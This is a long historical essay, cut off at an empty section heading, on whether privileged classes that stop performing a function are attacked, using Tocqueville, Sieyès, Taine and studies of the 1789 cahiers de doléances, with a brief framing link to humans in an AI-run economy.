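# Privilege without function: why aristocracies that stopped governing fell, and whether humans in an AI-run economy would follow

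## What does it mean for a privileged class to lose its function?

In most agrarian societies a small hereditary class lived on what other people produced, and the law guaranteed its position. European nobles collected dues from villages and escaped taxes that their neighbours paid. In China, princes and hereditary soldiers received regular payments from the state. In exchange, these classes usually fought, settled disputes or governed. Some historians and sociologists have long argued that this exchange kept them safe, and that a class which keeps its income after dropping its duties invites attack. The French writer Alexis de Tocqueville made the argument famous in *The State of Society in France Before the Revolution of 1789*, where he used it to explain why the Revolution turned on nobles who by then governed very little. The argument also bears on what would happen to humans living off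 an economy that AI systems ran without them.

### Privilege and function

A privilege is a legal right to income, exemption or rank that others in the same society do not have. Emmanuel Joseph Sieyès, a clergyman who became a leading pamphleteer of the French Revolution, gave a similar definition in his 1788 *Essai sur les privilèges*. He wrote that every privilege either excuses its holder from a law or gives him an exclusive right to something the law forbids to nobody. He distinguished privileges from rewards, such as a salary, a promotion for bravery or a pension for wounds, which people receive for something they did. A privilege does not depend on what its holder has done, and Sieyès complained that the holder may become corrupt and still demand everyone's respect.

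In *The Acquisitive Society*, the English economic historian R. H. Tawney (1920) used "privilege" more narrowly, for "a right to which no corresponding function is attached". That definition suits a polemic, but under it a noble who fights in return for his dues has no privilege, so nobody could check whether privileges last longer when their holders do some work for them.

A function is a service that a privileged class performs for others or for the state, such as defence, justice or administration. Canon lawyers distinguish "onerous" privileges, which carry matching duties, from purely gratuitous ones, according to the Catholic Encyclopedia's article on privilege (New Advent). When a class loses its function, its onerous privileges become gratuitous.

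It is harder to tell whether a class performs a real function or only claims to. In *Social Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*, which compares how landlords and peasants fared as societies modernised, Barrington Moore (1966) proposed that a detached observer ask two questions. Would something go wrong in the society if the class stopped its activity? And what resources do people need to carry out that activity effectively? Moore conceded that the answers would always be rough, but he thought they had an objective core, since it is not hard to see whether a lord keeps enemies out or is in league with them.

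An outside observer has to judge whether a payment is fair, because if "fair" just means whatever peasants put up with, the claim that peasants tolerate fair lords is true by definition.

### The bargain

The arrangement Moore described existed in many societies. An overlord protected a village from outside enemies and often judged its disputes. A priest explained misfortune and gave the social order his blessing. In return, they took a surplus in labour, crops or, less often in early times, money. In feudal Europe the overlord was the seigneur, the holder of a lordship. In parts of India he was the zamindar, roughly halfway between a lord and an official, and in China he was a landlord who depended on the imperial bureaucracy. Where the state paid the privileged class, the villagers' contribution reached it through tax-funded stipends or tax exemptions.

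The privileged described the bargain in much the same way. In 1776 the finance minister Turgot proposed a tax on income from land that all owners would pay, including nobles. The Parlement de Paris, a royal high court whose judges were mostly noble, objected. It told the king that the clergy teach, conduct worship and relieve the poor, while nobles give their blood to defend the state and advise the sovereign. Everyone else, it said, cannot render such distinguished services and so contributes taxes, industry and bodily labour. This is good evidence of what nobles thought justified their exemptions, but poor evidence that many of them still fought for the state in 1776.

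Moore argued that the bargain holds only if the contribution of those who fight, rule and pray is obvious to the peasant, and the peasant's payments are not grossly out of proportion to it. The first condition is hard to meet, because a defence so good that no raider ever comes can look to a peasant much like no defence at all.

### How a class loses its function

The state often takes over the class's function. Moore saw this as the usual effect of centralised monarchy, in which royal armies and officials replaced the lord as protector. But in France and Russia, the crown left most of the lord's claims on the peasants in place and enforced them, because it could not risk alienating the nobility completely.

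A class can also lose its function because warfare changes, even if no one else takes over its role. A hereditary corps of mounted archers may keep drilling and collecting stipends long after firearms have made its skill useless. Or the ruler may release the class from its duties, as the Russian crown did in 1762 when it freed its nobles from compulsory service.

Some of these routes are more visible than others. When royal officials do a lord's old work in front of his tenants, the tenants can compare them with him. A release from duty happens on a known date. Military obsolescence can go unnoticed for decades, until a lost war exposes it.

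The loss need not be total either, because Moore's account depends on the ratio of service to payment. He pointed out that a lord can become more exploitative while his peasants grow richer, if he takes more and does less during a period of general improvement. A rising standard of living before a revolt therefore does not refute the argument.

### Three mechanisms

In the chapter *Property and Creative Work*, Tawney treated the danger to a class that loses its function as almost a law of history: "few functionless aristocracies have survived". He gave more than one reason and did not separate them. He wrote that property rested on a moral principle, which the French nobility broke by keeping its rights while giving up its functions. He also observed that salaried managers had already replaced the owners of industry, so nobody could defend those owners as irreplaceable. Resentment and replaceability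 are separate dangers to a class, and a shortage of public money is a third.

The mechanism most people have in mind is legitimacy. A class that loses its function becomes hated because people no longer see what they get for what they pay. Markoff (1990), in *Peasants Protest*, a study of French grievances in 1789, notes that James Scott and Samuel Popkin, two theorists of peasant politics who disagree about much else, both think peasants respond to the balance between what the powerful take and what they give. He also cites the villagers of Lassay, who accepted that a public registry of legal acts was useful but wanted the registration tax cut to the cost of paying the people who ran it. The editors' note to *Cahiers from Rural Districts*, a selection of village complaints from the same year, describes peasants who had come to see lords as creditors rather than protectors.

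The leverage mechanism needs no hatred. Losing its function makes a class weak, because nobody is hurt when it withdraws its service. The American sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, supplied the underlying theory. One actor's dependence on another rises with how much he wants something the other controls, and falls as he becomes able to get it elsewhere. Power is the same quantity seen from the other side:

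P(lord over village) = D(village on lord)

Emerson listed four changes that wear down such an advantage. In a village, for example, a long peace might make the villagers care less about protection, or royal troops might provide it instead. The lord might come to need their payments more, as Moore thought happened when court life and goods from the towns raised lords' expenses. Or the villages might band together, so that he could not turn from one to another for payment.

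Emerson also insisted that power belongs to a relation, never to a person. So a lord can lose all power over his tenants and still have plenty over the king, which would explain why the French and Russian crowns kept enforcing dues for lords the villages could have done without.

Sieyès made the same point with less detachment in *What is the Third Estate?* (1789). He claimed that commoners already did nineteen-twentieths of the work in the army, the courts, the church and the administration, and that a nation without its privileged order would be "something more". He was addressing Moore's first question, but he had already decided on his answer.

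In the cost mechanism, the people who keep the state's accounts cut a class without a function when the state that pays for it runs short of money. Sieyès saw part of this too. He argued that if an office is reserved for a caste, the public has to support the man who does the work, the members of the caste who do none, and all their families. Before long, he said, the government is creating posts to suit the people who fill them.

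The mechanisms can all operate at once, but they predict different things.

| Mechanism | Who attacks | When | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Those who pay, such as villagers who owe dues | After the service has visibly stopped, often when a new demand draws attention to it | None |
| Leverage | Anyone who wants the income and no longer needs the class: crown, rival elite or tenants | Once a substitute works and the class's other backers let go | Whatever the class can still bargain for |
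| Cost | Ministers and treasury officials | In a fiscal crisis, or when recipients multiply faster than revenue | Partial |

The timing in the first row relies on an observation by Moore that contradicts simpler versions of the argument. He thought peasants come to accept slow deterioration as part of normal life, but are infuriated by a sudden imposition that affects many of them at once and breaks accepted rules. A lord's service that fades over a century might therefore provoke nobody until he raises his fees.

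The last row is marked "partial" because a full buyout would save the state nothing. Suppose the state pays a stipend of 10 a year for ever and can borrow at 5 per cent. The fair price for buying out the stipend is 200, and borrowing 200 costs 10 a year in interest. A government that acts to save money therefore has to pay less than the privilege is worth, though it may pay something to keep the losers quiet.

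### A village with 100 units

A hypothetical village grows 100 units of grain a year. Its lord takes 10, and he keeps away raiders who would otherwise carry off 15. The village keeps 90 units, 5 more than it would without him.

Now the king stations troops on the border and the raiders stop coming. The lord supplies nothing and still takes 10. The village keeps 90, exactly as before, but without him it would keep 100. Nobody has become poorer, and yet he has gone from a gain of 5 to a loss of 10. (If the king charges the village 6 for the troops, it keeps 84 and pays two protectors for the work of one.)

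On the legitimacy mechanism, villagers judge a lord by comparing what they pay him with what he gives them. They used to get 15 in return for dues of 10, and now they pay the same dues and get nothing. Lowering the dues may not help. A lord who takes 4 and gives nothing can seem worse than one who took 10 and gave 15, so a light burden could attract more hatred than a heavy one.

On the leverage mechanism, the lord is exposed because his threat to leave has lost its force. His protection used to be worth 15 to the village, so the villagers would have paid him even if they loathed him. Now it is worth nothing, and their fondness would not protect him. The two mechanisms separate more cleanly if the raiders remain and a second captain offers the same protection for 4. The lord still performs a real service, and on the legitimacy mechanism he has little to fear as long as the villagers compare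 the 10 they pay him with the 15 his protection is worth. But they could keep 96 by switching, so he can no longer charge them 10. In the opposite case, a lord who does nothing but keeps fifty armed men in his tower is safe as long as the men stay loyal, even though his tenants despise him.

The cost mechanism has little effect in this village while the tenants pay the lord directly, although the king may notice 10 units that he could be taxing. If the king instead collects the 10 and pays it to the lord as a stipend, he at first gets defence worth 15 in return, but later gets nothing. The stipend survives out of habit in good years, but when revenue falls short by 10, it is the only expense that can be cut without hurting anyone except the lord. If the lord has three sons who each inherit a full stipend, the bill reaches 30 within a generation.

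### What would count against the argument

The most direct counter-evidence is idle classes that are left alone, and Tawney himself gave an example. He wrote that the owner of urban land performs no function as owner and merely has a right of private taxation, yet this kind of property was as secure in his day as it had been a century earlier. His partial explanation was that people with small savings defend large fortunes because they fear that an attack on idle property will reach their own. That may well be right, but then an idle class's safety depends on its allies as well as its usefulness, and the fall of classes that lose their function is a tendency rather than a law of history.

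Tawney gave no count of aristocracies, either. Historians write less about functionless classes that quietly kept their money than about those that were violently overthrown. A defender of the argument can also always reply that a surviving class has not fallen yet. But if a class keeps its income for a century after its duties end, then loses it in a war that equally ruins elites that still had duties, lost function explains very little about its fall.

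Attacks on useful classes would also count against the argument, but they are hard to judge because a service to one group can injure another. Moore thought that Charles I was executed partly because the Tudors and Stuarts had tried to protect peasants from landowners who were turning to commercial farming. The crown was performing a function, and doing so made enemies of those landowners. Any test of the argument therefore has to take into account whom a class served and who led the attack on it.

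France in 1789 casts some doubt on the legitimacy mechanism, in which people come to hate a privileged class after it stops serving them. That spring, communities across the country drew up lists of grievances called *cahiers de doléances*. *Top Ten Grievances on the Eve of Revolution*, a summary of Markoff's counts, shows that lords' dues and lords' courts are missing from the ten most common subjects even in the rural lists, where the monarchy's powers dominate. Markoff also reports that until the spring of 1789 rural protests against the state's taxes and other activities far outnumbered protests against lords, although protests against lords were rising. On a simple reading of the argument, lords should have drawn more protest than the state, because the state was still doing the work of governing. But counts of complaints do not measure their strength, and Markoff found that villages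 that did raise a particular seigneurial right tended to make more radical demands about it than townsmen did.

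## Why did Tocqueville think French nobles were hated more for governing less?

For *The Old Regime and the Revolution* (1856), Tocqueville worked from the files of the royal administration, because he thought books alone could not show who had run the French countryside before 1789. He opens Book II with the puzzle that the Revolution set out to abolish what remained of medieval institutions, yet broke out in a country where those institutions weighed on people least.

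Tocqueville compared French peasants with German ones. In most German states in 1788, a peasant could not leave his lord's estate, and if he ran away, the lord could bring him back by force. He needed the lord's consent to marry or change his trade. In some states his labour dues took three days a week. He also carted the lord's crops, ran his errands and spent several years of his youth as a servant in the manor house. Tocqueville found these rules, still in force, in the law code that Prussia issued just as the Revolution was breaking out.

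French peasants had long been free to move, trade and work. Serfdom had disappeared from Normandy by the thirteenth century and lingered only in one or two eastern provinces. Many of the charges the French most detested, including tithes and perpetual dues on land, also existed in England, where by Tocqueville's account people barely noticed them. The size of the burden therefore could not explain why the French hated their nobles.

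### Owners who had escaped their lords

Tocqueville gave two main causes. French peasants had come to own land, and their lords no longer governed them.

His evidence for the first came partly from tax lists. A law of 1790 required every parish to record its landed properties, and he compared a few of the surviving lists with the tax rolls of his own day. The earlier lists had between half and two-thirds as many landowners as the later ones, although the French population had since grown by more than a quarter. If these villages grew at the national rate, landowners' share of the population had already been at least 60 to 80 per cent of what it was in the 1850s. A few villages cannot represent all of France, but Arthur Young, an English agricultural writer who toured the country at the time, also thought that peasants owned half the soil.

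Ownership matters because it determines who bears the dues. Suppose a field yields 30 livres a year after the cultivator has fed his family and bought his seed, and the seigneur takes dues of 5. A tenant who has to pay the dues will offer a rent of 25 livres instead of 30, so the landowner bears the loss. A peasant who owns the field has no rent to reduce, so he is 5 livres poorer every year. This is why Tocqueville thought a tenant would hardly care about tithes or dues.

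Tocqueville did not pursue how dues would affect the price of land. A peasant who knows that a field carries dues of 5 livres a year should pay about 100 livres less for it, if money earns 5 per cent. He then loses nothing by the dues unless they rise. But the peasant Tocqueville imagined was so hungry for land that he would pay any price, and he kept facing his neighbours' claims after he bought it. He owed one of them a fee on the purchase. He paid them tolls at the river and charges at the market, had to grind his corn at their mill, and could not drive off the game that ate his crops. He also could not pay a lump sum to end the dues.

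The second cause was that other people now did the lord's work. Parish officers, some appointed by the intendant (the royal official who ran the province) and others elected by the villagers, assessed taxes, repaired the church, built schools and went to court in the village's name. The seigneur no longer collected taxes, called out the militia, announced the king's orders or distributed his relief. He still had a court, but the crown had cut its powers so far that he valued it mainly for the income. He had kept his financial privileges, and in some places they had grown.

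Intendants told their deputies that the seigneur was "only the principal inhabitant" of the parish. This is weaker evidence than it seems that lords had stopped governing, because the intendants were the lords' rivals and were saying how they wanted their deputies to treat the lords. Later historians have also found lords who still did useful work.

Tocqueville compared the medieval nobility to a modern government. People put up with its demands because it kept order, administered justice and helped the weak. He argued that if French lords had still done these things, peasants would have seen the dues as a natural part of how the country worked. Once the lords stopped, peasants were paying the same dues to a neighbour who no longer governed them. This explanation is almost entirely about lost legitimacy, and Hannah Arendt, the political philosopher, later extended it to all wealth without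 a visible function.

Tocqueville's argument requires both that peasants owned their land and that their lords had stopped governing. If a lord still governs, a peasant who owns his land loses money to the dues but can see what he gets for it. A tenant whose lord does nothing can see that he gets nothing, but the dues cost him little. Only a peasant who owns his land and has an idle lord both loses money and resents getting nothing for it.

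### Do the comparisons separate the two causes?

| Place | Peasant landowners | Lords' role in local life | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of France | Many | Little governing | Revolution |
| Rhineland | Many | Peasants almost as free as in France | Revolutionary feeling spread fastest |
| Most of Germany | Few | Extensive control | Revolutionary feeling spread slowly |
| England | Few by the 1780s | Extensive government | No revolution |

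The Rhineland is the best of these cases because it shows the pattern inside Germany, although it also lay next to France. But wherever peasants owned land, they had also largely escaped their lords, so the table cannot show that both causes were necessary, and ownership alone might have been enough.

A better test would be a place where peasants owned land and lords still governed. English copyholders, who owned land subject to the dues of a manor, come close. The English legal historian Henry Maine, in *The Decay of Feudal Property in France and England* (1883), doubted that any well-attested French due lacked at least a trace of an English counterpart. When a copyholder died or sold his land, the lord of the manor could charge up to two years' value of the land. Some lords could also seize a dead copyholder's most valuable possession, and one took the most valuable racehorse of its day.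 Yet copyhold caused no political upheaval in England.

That fits Tocqueville's account, because the English lord of the manor was a country gentleman with real authority, whereas Maine called the French seigneur "administratively a cipher". But Maine also explained the difference by the fact that copyholders were a much smaller class than French peasant owners, and that royal judges had long ago capped the fees they owed. Copyholders also compared themselves with tenant farmers, who paid rent every half-year, rather than with nobles, as French peasants did.

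He also pointed out that French lords and peasants were constantly in court over whether a lord had to produce written proof of his rights. When peasants burned châteaux in 1789, they were trying to destroy the title deeds. They would have gained from this even if their lords had still governed, so the fires are poor evidence that peasants hated the lords for no longer governing.

An intendant of Anjou once complained that the local gentry preferred living among their peasants to attending the king. Tocqueville identified Anjou with the later Vendée, where country gentlemen took up arms for the monarchy, and he attributed their resistance to the influence they had kept over the peasants. But Anjou had an intendant, as other provinces did. If its lords had also lost most of their official duties, then living nearby and staying on good terms with the villagers protected them better than governing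 did.

Elsewhere, Tocqueville thought, even a noble who stayed at home could be absent in feeling. He did not share the peasants' taxes or work with them on public business, he was often short of money, and he came to see his tenants as debtors. Losing power could therefore make a lord harsher about collecting his dues and make his position harder to justify. It also left him with nobody to call on for help. Tocqueville wrote that when other classes rose against the nobles, the nobles were alone and could only flee. This part of his argument relies on the leverage mechanism.

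This explanation assumes that the nobles were hated. Tocqueville illustrated that hatred with an imagined peasant in his chapter on feudal dues. But the grievance lists of 1789 contain more complaints about the state than about the lords, which suggests that he overstated how uniform the hatred was.

### A tax exemption that grew by itself

Nobles were largely exempt from the taille, the main direct tax of royal France. In the fifteenth century, under Charles VII, it raised 1.2 million livres, and Tocqueville observed that an exemption from so small a tax was worth little. Under Louis XVI it raised 80 million. Each increase in the tax widened the gap between the nobles and their neighbours, even though the nobles were granted nothing new. The 67-fold rise exaggerates the change, since the livre had lost much of its value and France had gained people and territory, but the exemption had become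 far more valuable.

Nobles were meanwhile providing less of the military service that might have excused their privilege. In parts of Germany, they paid special taxes in place of the service that rulers no longer demanded. In France, the crown imposed militia service from the seventeenth century, and peasants did almost all of it.

Tocqueville conceded that the inequality was more apparent than real. Nobles were exempt from the taille, but their tenants paid it and could offer less rent because of it. Late in his reign, Louis XIV had also created two taxes that nobles as well as commoners legally owed. By the end of the old monarchy, those two taxes together brought in more than the taille, 118 million livres against 91 million. The French historian Hippolyte Taine gives these figures in *The Ancient Regime* (1875), drawing on the finance minister Necker.

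Even when nobles and commoners owed the same tax, the crown collected it politely from nobles and harshly from everyone else. Tocqueville thought that inequality people could see did more harm than inequality that only cost them money. Each year's tax assessment marked nobles off from commoners again and left the two groups with no common interest in keeping taxes down. He also believed that at least as many middle-class people as nobles had obtained exemptions, often by buying an office, and peasants resented them too.

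### Why England's landowners were safer

Tocqueville distinguished an aristocracy, a body of leading men who govern, from a caste, which people enter by birth. The medieval French nobility was both, since its members inherited their rank but also governed, alongside commoners. In some lordships as many as 200 landholders, many of them not noble, had to attend the lord's court and help him judge disputes.

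The French nobility lost its share in government while its members gained new personal privileges. It was harder for a man of low birth to become an army officer under Louis XVI than under Louis XIV. In England, landowners went on governing and became less sharply separated from other classes. Tocqueville judged this separation by marriage. A great English nobleman's daughter could marry a newly risen man without disgrace, whereas old and new families in France still avoided marrying each other sixty years after the Revolution.

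France had about 4,000 offices that made their holders noble, and it had never been easier to become a noble than in 1789. Tocqueville therefore did not attribute England's greater safety to an upper class that was easier to join. But a new noble in France crossed a visible line and escaped taxes that his former equals still paid. Commoners complained more about new nobles than old ones and asked the crown to make entry harder.

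This fits poorly with his main argument. The offices that conferred nobility were judicial, financial and administrative, so at least some of the new nobles must have done public work. If people resented them more than they resented idle families with old titles, envy of the privilege mattered more than the lack of service.

### Sieyès and Taine

Sieyès was trying to stir up the hatred that Tocqueville tried to explain nearly seventy years later. Columbia College's *The French Revolution*, an introduction for students, repeats a report that Sieyès's pamphlet on the Third Estate, the commoners, sold 30,000 copies within three weeks of its publication in January 1789. That shows the argument had an audience, though presumably more among pamphlet buyers than among peasants.

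In his pamphlet *Qu'est-ce que le Tiers état ?*, Sieyès also called the nobility a caste, but he defined a caste as a class of men who had no function and enjoyed privileges merely because they existed. He compared it to a growth that lives off a plant's sap and dries the plant out. He wrote that the nobility might be a burden on the nation but could not be part of it. He exempted the clergy from this criticism because they had a profession, and the Church could turn away a dishonest candidate, whereas nobody could refuse a man born into the nobility.

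In the same chapter, Sieyès complained that nobles held all the well-paid and honourable posts in the army, the courts, the Church and the administration. A class that monopolises the senior offices can hardly have no functions. Sieyès tried to resolve this by arguing that commoners would fill the top posts better. His case therefore rests mainly on the leverage mechanism, and his complaint about the expense of a caste adds the cost mechanism.

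Taine began with nobles who had earned their position. In the tenth century, he wrote, a lord was whoever stood and fought when others fled or paid ransom, and peasants gave him labour and dues because he made it safe to sow a field. By the eighteenth century, the lord's successors were supposed to earn their privileges in two other ways, by governing locally and by restraining royal spending as English lords did in Parliament, but they did neither.

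He relied heavily on Tocqueville for local government, so his agreement is not independent confirmation. But he added that Prussian lords had duties to match their powers. The code that let a lord punish a peasant for drunkenness also required him to see that his peasants were educated and to help them when they were destitute.

Taine's own research gave a more sympathetic picture of the French lords who stayed at home. He found that most of them treated villagers kindly, but many were too poor to forgive the dues they lived on. Absentees often sold the right to collect their dues to contractors, who made a profit by pressing the peasants hard. Hunting was his strongest example of a service that had become harmful. Lords had once hunted the wolves and boars that threatened the village, but their exclusive right to hunt later protected deer and rabbits. In one parish near Meulan, rabbits destroyed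 enough grain to feed 800 people for a year.

He also found five bundles of petitions on behalf of monasteries that revolutionary legislators were considering closing. Seven hundred families in one district asked to keep the monks who had fed them. Peasants evidently could tell useful privileged bodies from useless ones and would defend the useful ones, as the legitimacy mechanism predicts. But the petitions did not save the monasteries. The state sold Church land to pay its debts.

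Taine collected examples of royal salaries paid for no work. Languedoc paid three sub-commandants 16,000 livres each for posts that dated from the wars of religion and no longer had any duties. One court lady became keeper of the queen's bed at 12,000 a year, although nobody knew what the keeper was supposed to do. Taine used these examples to explain why taxpayers would turn on the court once they learned where their money went, so his argument still relied more on legitimacy than on cost. The examples do not show how much of the royal budget went to idle nobles.

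Taine explains the collapse itself more by the leverage that lesser nobles and clergy had over their superiors. The great nobles and bishops had kept the best posts and pensions for themselves, and in 1789 their subordinates deserted them. Provincial nobles refused to elect court grandees to the Estates General, the national assembly that the king had summoned for the first time since 1614. Parish priests, many of whom lived on a few hundred livres a year while their bishops had tens of thousands, took 208 of the clergy's 300 seats. Taine held that their defection at the critical moment forced the two privileged orders to join the commoners in a single assembly.

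## Were the French nobles really idle, and is that why they were attacked?

Lords' courts were still hearing cases across rural France when revolutionary legislators abolished them in 1789. Tocqueville thought the crown had cut the courts' powers so far that lords kept them mainly for the money. Historians who have since studied the courts, the army and the tax system describe a busier nobility than Tocqueville did. If they are right, idleness cannot explain why people hated the nobles. Even where nobles were idle, people may have attacked them for other reasons.

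### The lord's court

In *Enlightened Feudalism*, Hayhoe found that villages in northern Burgundy made many of their own rules but relied on the lord's court to enforce them, because neighbourly pressure alone was not enough. He also found that the courts were more efficient and professional than most historians had assumed. Provincial officials had quietly encouraged them to use simpler procedures in small disputes. Villagers would have noticed the loss of such a court, which was Moore's test of a real function.

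The same reforms also made the courts more useful to the lords, who increasingly used them to prosecute people who stole wood, poached game or failed to pay their dues. Hayhoe argues that this helped provoke the later revolts. The region's cahiers contain both praise for the courts' part in village life and criticism of them for supporting the lord's other claims. These peasants valued the court but resented how the lord used it, whereas Tocqueville expected peasants to accept the dues of a lord who still judged their disputes.

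In south-western France the courts were worse. Crubaugh, in *Balancing the Scales of Justice*, found that they were typically slow and expensive, so country people had trouble using them. The elected justices of the peace who replaced them during the Revolution settled quarrels quickly. The legal historian Clère (2005), in *L'abolition des droits féodaux en France*, adds that peasants who criticised lords' courts in 1789 focused on the courts' punishments and gave them little credit for handling small civil cases locally.

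Clère names seven regions where peasants revolted in July 1789. They include the country around Langres, just north of Burgundy, and the Mâconnais, in its south, but nowhere in the south-west. If useless lords attracted more hatred, the south-west should have risen before Burgundy. The order of the revolts is only weak evidence against Tocqueville, because revolts also spread from neighbour to neighbour, and peasants in parts of the south-west rose the following winter.

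Historians disagree even about Burgundy. Root (1992), in *Peasants and King in Burgundy*, studied villages in the north-east of the province and concluded that their lords did very little for them by the later eighteenth century. In the early seventeenth century, lords had still protected villagers from armies and brigands, spoken for them in the provincial assembly and shielded them from royal taxes. By the 1760s villagers were calling the intendant "the protector of communities", a phrase they had once used only for the lord. The disagreement probably comes partly from the sources. Root relied largely on the intendants' files and on lawsuits, where lords and villagers appear as opponents, while Hayhoe studied the courts' daily work. Both can be right if the lords still ran their courts but had lost their other functions.

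### Officers, investors and taxpayers

Nobles did far more for the state than for their villages. They supplied most of the army's officers. In 1781 the war minister, Ségur, ruled that men entering the army as officers had to prove four generations of nobility on their father's side, with a few exceptions. Historians long treated this rule as the best evidence of an "aristocratic reaction", in which nobles united to exclude commoners and demanded more from their tenants.

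David Bien (1974), in *La Réaction aristocratique avant 1789*, argued that the rule mainly shut out the sons of newly ennobled families, because few commoners were becoming officers that way. Its supporters believed that boys from old military families would make more serious soldiers than boys whose fathers had bought their rank. On this account, the supporters were trying to do the nobility's military job better. William Doyle (1972), in *Was There an Aristocratic Reaction in Pre-Revolutionary France?*, doubted that there had been any general reaction, because nobles had long held most of the high posts and lords had always revised the registers of what their tenants owed.

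Military service did not make the nobles popular with everyone. *Top Ten Grievances on the Eve of Revolution* lists the lack of openings for a military career among the ten most common subjects in the towns' cahiers. Townsmen were objecting that nobles kept a function to themselves, which is nearly the opposite of complaining that they had given one up. The subject is missing from the villages' top ten, where a peasant whose lord had a son in a distant regiment still saw nobody defending the village.

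Guy Chaussinand-Nogaret (1976), in *La Noblesse au XVIIIe siècle*, described nobles who invested in mines, ironworks and overseas trade, and who often held liberal opinions. The noble cahiers partly support his account. Shapiro and Markoff, in *Officially Solicited Petitions*, found that about 10 per cent of the demands in a typical noble document were to abolish something, and only 1.4 per cent were to keep something as it was. In the Third Estate's documents, the figures were 14.5 and 1.2 per cent. In general, then, the nobles were not defending the old order. But owning an ironworks did not justify the dues a noble collected from a village elsewhere.

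The nobles were much more guarded about those dues. More than a fifth of their cahiers do not mention seigneurial rights. The rest contain an average of 5.5 demands about them, compared with 17.4 in the Third Estate's documents. Among the dozen rights that nobles discussed most, the more Third Estate assemblies raised a right, the less often nobles asked to keep it, with a correlation of −0.69. Shapiro and Markoff think the nobles kept quiet because they knew they could not defend their dues in terms that many others would accept. Disagreement among the nobles also encouraged silence. Still, many nobles did not try to explain what the country got in return for the dues, though they had good reason to do so in early 1789.

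Tax exemptions were the other supposed proof that nobles took and gave nothing back. C. B. A. Behrens (1963) argued in *Nobles, Privileges and Taxes in France* that historians had greatly exaggerated them. Markoff points out that if Behrens was right, it is all the more striking how much the villages' complaints about taxation concerned privilege. Their cahiers propose various formulas for sharing the burden, and some propose none, but the villagers cared that everyone should have to contribute and that rank should make no difference. Nobles who paid part of their share apparently got little credit for it, because the law still treated them as a separate kind of taxpayer.

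### Did power cause the discontent?

Miller (2020), in *Feudalism, venality, and revolution*, rejects Tocqueville's starting point, arguing that royal government had never really pushed lords and office-holders aside. It still consisted of lordships and of offices that people bought and passed on to their heirs. In the late 1770s and 1780s, Louis XVI called assemblies of landowners in the provinces to discuss the budget crisis. Lords and office-holders widely opposed these assemblies, which they saw as a threat to their hereditary power over commoners. In Miller's view, that power upheld the inequality that drove people to revolt.

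Tocqueville's account implies that hostility was greatest where lords had the least power left, while Miller's implies that it was greatest where they had the most. No historian has yet ranked the provinces by the power of their lords and compared that ranking with the revolts, and it would be hard to do. The resistance to the assemblies shows that lords and office-holders thought they had something worth defending, but that may have been rank and fees rather than power. Clère is closer to Tocqueville here, since he thinks lords had lost most of their political role by 1789, apart from the courts.

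The disagreement is partly about words. A lord whose judge fines a villager for gathering wood is exercising power over the villager without doing him a service. Miller's evidence that lords still had power therefore does not show that they still had a function, meaning something they did for other people. It does weaken Tocqueville's picture of the lord as merely a neighbour with an income. Owning the court made the lord more dangerous than that, and gave the villagers a better reason to want to be rid of him.

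### What villages asked for in 1789

Tocqueville believed that the cahiers recorded the nation's feelings in perfect freedom, but he read them without a systematic method. Shapiro and Markoff systematically coded a sample of 748 cahiers from rural parishes, 166 from the nobility and 198 from the Third Estate assemblies that sent deputies to Versailles. The urban elite had the most influence in those assemblies. Shapiro and Markoff split each document into separate demands, about 100,000 in all, and gave every demand one of 1,227 codes for its subject and one of 91 standard codes for the action it called for. For example, "Abolish the salt tax" has the salt tax as its subject and abolition as its action.

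Markoff reports that parish cahiers averaged 40 demands, noble cahiers 158 and Third Estate cahiers 234. A Third Estate assembly could mention almost anything that bothered any of its members, while a village had to choose which grievances to include.

George Taylor (1972), in *Revolutionary and Non-Revolutionary Content in the Cahiers de Doléances of 1789*, concluded from an earlier count that peasants were not especially hostile to their lords. Few parishes asked for anything like what the revolutionary assemblies later did, and fewer parishes than Third Estate assemblies mentioned any given seigneurial right. Markoff accepts both findings. But Taylor's codes did not separate the subject of a grievance from the action demanded, so he could not tell how radical villages were on the subjects they raised.

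The difference can be large. Suppose 20 of 100 villages mention the lord's mill and 15 of those want to abolish his monopoly, while 60 of 100 town assemblies mention it and 30 of those want to abolish it. If we count only demands for abolition, the towns look twice as radical. But among those that mention the mill, three-quarters of the villages want the monopoly abolished, compared with half of the towns. Markoff found the same pattern in the real parishes.

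Markoff's result shows that some villages were very hostile to particular rights, but not that most were. A village with room for 40 demands would mention the mill only if it was a serious nuisance, so the villages that mentioned it were probably the angriest ones.

Seven of the parishes' ten most common subjects are royal taxes or royal labour services, and none is a seigneurial right. This is partly because the list counts each right separately. Complaints about lords are divided among mills, ovens, tolls, dovecotes, hunting and many other rights, and no village suffered from all of them. Root notes, for instance, that by the late eighteenth century lords in most provinces outside Burgundy no longer forced peasants to bake in the lord's oven. Dislike of lords could therefore be widespread without any one right reaching the top ten. But complaints about salt are also divided, between the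 salt tax and the salt monopoly, and both are in the top ten.

The lord's own judge often chaired the village meeting. Shapiro and Markoff tested whether this kept villagers from criticising their lords, and found that complaints about seigneurial rights were just as numerous and strong when the judge presided. Their finding counts against Clère's view that peasants could not say everything they felt in front of such men.

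When villagers said nothing about their lord, the most likely reason is that they had worse problems. They did leave out some serious problems, since fewer than 1 per cent of parish cahiers contain complaints about food, although bread prices were soaring that spring and food riots were the most common form of rural protest. Shapiro and Markoff suggest that villagers avoided the subject because it set families with grain to sell against families who had to buy it. That explanation does not work well for dues, which rich and poor peasants in Root's villages both saw as an obstacle.

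### Did villagers go easier on burdens that bought them something?

If villagers judged a charge by what they got for it, they should have wanted to reform useful charges and abolish useless ones, and to some extent they did. They often complained about forced labour on the roads, but everybody could see the roads. Markoff contrasts this with the taxes on salt and drink, which paid for nothing a villager could point to. The private company that collected the salt tax was also highly visible, and one village near Rouen called the company's employees leeches, vermin and a plague. Villagers even distinguished between taxes on legal documents. Most of those with a view on the *centième denier*, a tax on transfers of property, wanted to abolish it, while other villages asked to merge the registration taxes into one.

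Tocqueville's account fits regular dues to lords less well. If peasants got nothing in return for these dues, as he held, villages should have wanted to abolish them without compensation. Markoff instead found extensive support for reforming regular payments, or for ending them with compensation. Clère likewise thinks that hardly any village asked to abolish all the dues without compensation, and that the boldest ones usually asked the lord to prove his title. Many villagers evidently treated the dues as a kind of property, which a person may own without doing anything to deserve it. They may also have asked for less than they wanted because they thought a moderate request was more likely to succeed. After 1789, peasants rarely paid the compensation the new laws required.

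Clère finds that villagers most criticised the rights that restricted personal freedom, followed by the lords' rights to keep pigeons, hunt and maintain rabbit warrens. Pigeons and rabbits ate the crops. These rights harmed peasants, who would have had reason to object to them however well their lords governed.

### Riots and lawsuits before 1789

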